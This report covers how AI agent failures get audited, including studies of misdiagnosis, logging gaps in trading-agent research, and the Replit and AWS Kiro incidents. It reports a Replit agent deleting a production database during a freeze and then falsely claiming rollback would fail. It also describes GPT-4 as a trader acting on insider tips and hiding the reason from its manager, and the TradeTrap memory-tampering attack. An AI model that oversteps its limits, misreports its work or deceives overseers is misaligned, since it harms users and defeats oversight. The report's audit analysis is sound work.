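Language models sometimes blame a specific step when the log doesn't show which one failed, and a wrong diagnosis does more damage when it sounds certain. Zhu and Pu made pairs of runs with different faulty steps, then hid enough of the logs that the two runs looked identical. The only correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, and the instructions allowed models to say so. With a fairly detailed log, Claude Opus 5 still named a step in 12.5% of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them.

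Telling the models to rule out other explanations first reduced this to 0% for Opus 5 and 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. It also raised the share of answerable cases that GPT-5.6 Sol gave up on from 24.3% to 34.0%. An investigator who asks a model for leads should use an instruction like this and check the suggested step herself, because some models will name a culprit whatever the log contains.

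Software does better when the question is broader and it can test its answer. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that sorts failures on a software-engineering benchmark into categories, such as agent mistakes or task defects. The best version could run code and tests in a sandbox. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.833 between this version and people, compared with 0.929 between people. The benefit of running code depended on the model.

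### What studies of trading agents record

Financial firms already have to explain their orders to supervisors, so research on trading agents might be expected to keep good records. Ren and colleagues checked whether published studies record enough to reconstruct a single decision. Their test has five parts:

1. time-stamped inputs, which establish what information was available to the agent
2. the agent's stated reasoning
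3. a link from the order to the intent or authorization behind it
4. the model version and configuration
5. any human approval, override or referral

No study recorded all five. The closest four recorded three each.

| Study | Inputs | Reasoning | Link to the order | Version and configuration | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, where six models traded cryptocurrency with real money | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
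| NextFund, which tracks agents that manage portfolios | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| FinAbstain, whose agent can decline to make a forecast | Yes | Yes | No | No | Referral to a person |
| Authority-Inference Separation, which checks orders with fixed code | No | No | Yes | Policy version | Approvals |

None of the four gets credit for recording the model version. The last one records which version of the trading policy applied, but this would not help an investigator who suspected the provider had changed the model.

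The result is not surprising, because most of these studies were designed to build an agent or measure its returns. Only two of the reviewed studies dealt with audit, incident review or supervisory examination.

The finding applies to published research and can't be used to estimate how well trading firms keep logs. Ren and colleagues don't say how many studies they coded. Their reference list has 130 entries, but it includes regulations and other surveys that they did not classify. One person did the coding, often from summaries, and Ren and colleagues call the results provisional. A study got credit for an item only if it used that item as evidence, so naming the model was not enough.

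The five parts are also debatable. Elsewhere in the survey, Ren and colleagues describe the test as reconstructing the inputs, retrieved context, tool calls, output and human intervention, without mentioning reasoning or the model version. The invoice company's record for invoice 48213 would meet every part of the five-part test except reasoning, which the provider left out. An auditor needs the reasoning less than the request or the approvals.

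Alpha Arena's trades are on a public blockchain, so a reviewer can verify what each model bought or sold without trusting the agent's log. Each order also came with a written justification, but in one test a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning. In another experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, GPT-4 acted as a trader, used an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

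Methods for tracing an error's consequences are even less developed. In TradeTrap, a study that tampered with trading agents, one attack on an agent's stored state led to a 61% loss without triggering the overall risk control. False memories persisted into later sessions. Ren and colleagues found no study that tested whether a reviewer could afterwards identify the original fault and every decision it affected.

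### Gaps in the financial agents' own logs

Khatchadourian's study of repeated decisions, one of the two that dealt with auditing, covers 2,957 runs on two synthetic tasks: reviewing suspicious transactions and handling faulty data. The table gives the percentage of cases in which every run recorded the same decision, and the percentage in which every run called the same tools in the same order.

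| Model | Runs per case | Transactions: decision | Transactions: tool order | Faulty data: decision | Faulty data: tool order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 68% | 66% | 94% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 68% | 41% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 72% | 44% | 64% | 20% |

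Most figures cover 50 cases, but Gemini 2.5 Pro has 44 and Opus 4 has only 25 for faulty data. GPT-OSS's 86% is a better result than Sonnet's 82% because it required eight matching runs rather than three, which is harder to achieve. All of these models are old, so the figures shouldn't be used to predict how current ones behave.

The study's code used the last label on each task's list as its default decision, which was "investigate" for transactions and "quarantine" for faulty data. The surviving records don't distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. The case with the negative trade price ended in "quarantine" all three times, so nobody can tell whether the model ever chose that label.

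The software also replaced the tool outputs with empty lists in the logs of cases where the decision changed between runs. These are the cases an investigator would most want to examine. She could still see which tools the agent called, but not whether different data had led to the different decisions. Anyone who didn't know about the replacement might think the tools had returned nothing.

The third defect is that the logs list a temperature of zero for the Claude models, but the requests left the setting out, so those models ran at the provider's default. A reader could easily conclude that Claude's outputs had varied this much at temperature zero. The company can avoid all three problems by saving each request as sent and each response as received, and never rewriting either.

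Published accounts disagree even on the study's size. The survey by Ren and colleagues describes more than 4,700 runs on three tasks, while the current version of the paper reports 2,957 runs on two and omits a portfolio task because its totals and labels were inconsistent. The survey was probably describing an earlier version. Anyone who cites a measurement from a paper that is still being revised should record the paper's version, as they would a model's.

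### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a software hosting company. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrote that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

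Lemkin published parts of the conversation, and Replit had its own system logs and backups. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. There was therefore little dispute about what had happened.

It is less clear why the freeze failed. The agent wrote that it had panicked, and many news stories repeated this. But the agent wrote that explanation after the deletion, so the explanation is no better evidence than any other account a model gives of itself. The agent's false statement about the rollback is another reason to check such accounts against the system.

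The most useful missing record is the complete request that the model received just before it issued the destructive command. In a long session, software may shorten or drop earlier messages, including the freeze instruction. If the instruction was missing from that request, the fault lay partly in the code that assembled it; otherwise, the model issued the command despite having received the instruction.

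In either case, the agent had permission to delete the data. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. These changes suggest that the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation and that nothing in the system enforced it.

### Amazon's Kiro and the AWS outage

The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that an AI coding tool had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) the previous December. The sources said engineers had let Amazon's agent Kiro make changes, and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

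Amazon disputed this account of the cause. It called the event user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said that Kiro by default asks for authorization before acting, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also said the interruption affected only one service, a tool for analyzing cloud costs, in one region in mainland China.

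Both accounts could be true. Kiro may have proposed the deletion, and the engineer's permissions may have let it go ahead without the usual second approval. The accounts differ mainly in which of these they call the cause. As with the invoice company's payment code, removing either one might have prevented the damage.

Amazon would have had Kiro's trace, the access logs and the history of the engineer's permissions, but the public argument relied on anonymous sources and company statements. The trace would show whether Kiro suggested the deletion or the engineer asked for it. An approval entry with a copy of what the engineer saw would show whether anyone knowingly accepted the deletion. The permission history would show who granted the broader access and when. Amazon later required a second person to review access to production systems, which fits its explanation but doesn't rule out the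 newspaper's.

### Which questions get answered

The same audit questions give very different results in the three cases.

| Question | Financial agent study | Replit | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the software ask the model? | Mostly known, but with a wrong temperature for Claude | Only part of the conversation is public | Not public |
| Which model answered? | Identifiers recorded | Not an issue in the dispute | Not an issue in the dispute |
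| What did the model return? | A label that may be a default | Partly public | Known only from anonymous sources |
| What happened next? | Tool names known, some results lost | Deletion and recovery confirmed | Interruption confirmed |
| Who had authorized it? | Not relevant to a synthetic task | The user had forbidden changes, but the agent had access | Disputed |

The damage was easiest to establish, because a database or an interrupted service leaves evidence outside the model. The exact request was much harder to recover. The main obstacle was the logs in the financial study and unclear authority in the Kiro case, while the Replit case involved both. Missing information about the model version mattered most in Anthropic's 2025 faults, when customers could not tell which servers had handled their requests. These are too few cases to say which obstacle is most common.

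Published incidents are also a selected sample, so nobody can calculate from them how often investigations succeed. The Replit case became public because a customer with a large audience posted about it, and the Kiro case because people talked to a newspaper. A company with complete logs may settle a complaint quickly and publish nothing, which would make published cases look worse than average. But a wrongly approved invoice that nobody notices never becomes an incident.

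An organization can measure its own success rate instead. Ren and colleagues suggest planting known faults, then checking whether reviewers find each fault's source and every decision it affected, and counting the unaffected decisions they wrongly flag. The invoice company could put 20 faults into a copy of its pipeline and give the logs to an investigator who doesn't know where the faults are. If she traced all 20, the company could be 95% confident that she would trace at least 86% of similar faults. It should copy the faults from its own past mistakes, since artificial ones may be easier to recognize.
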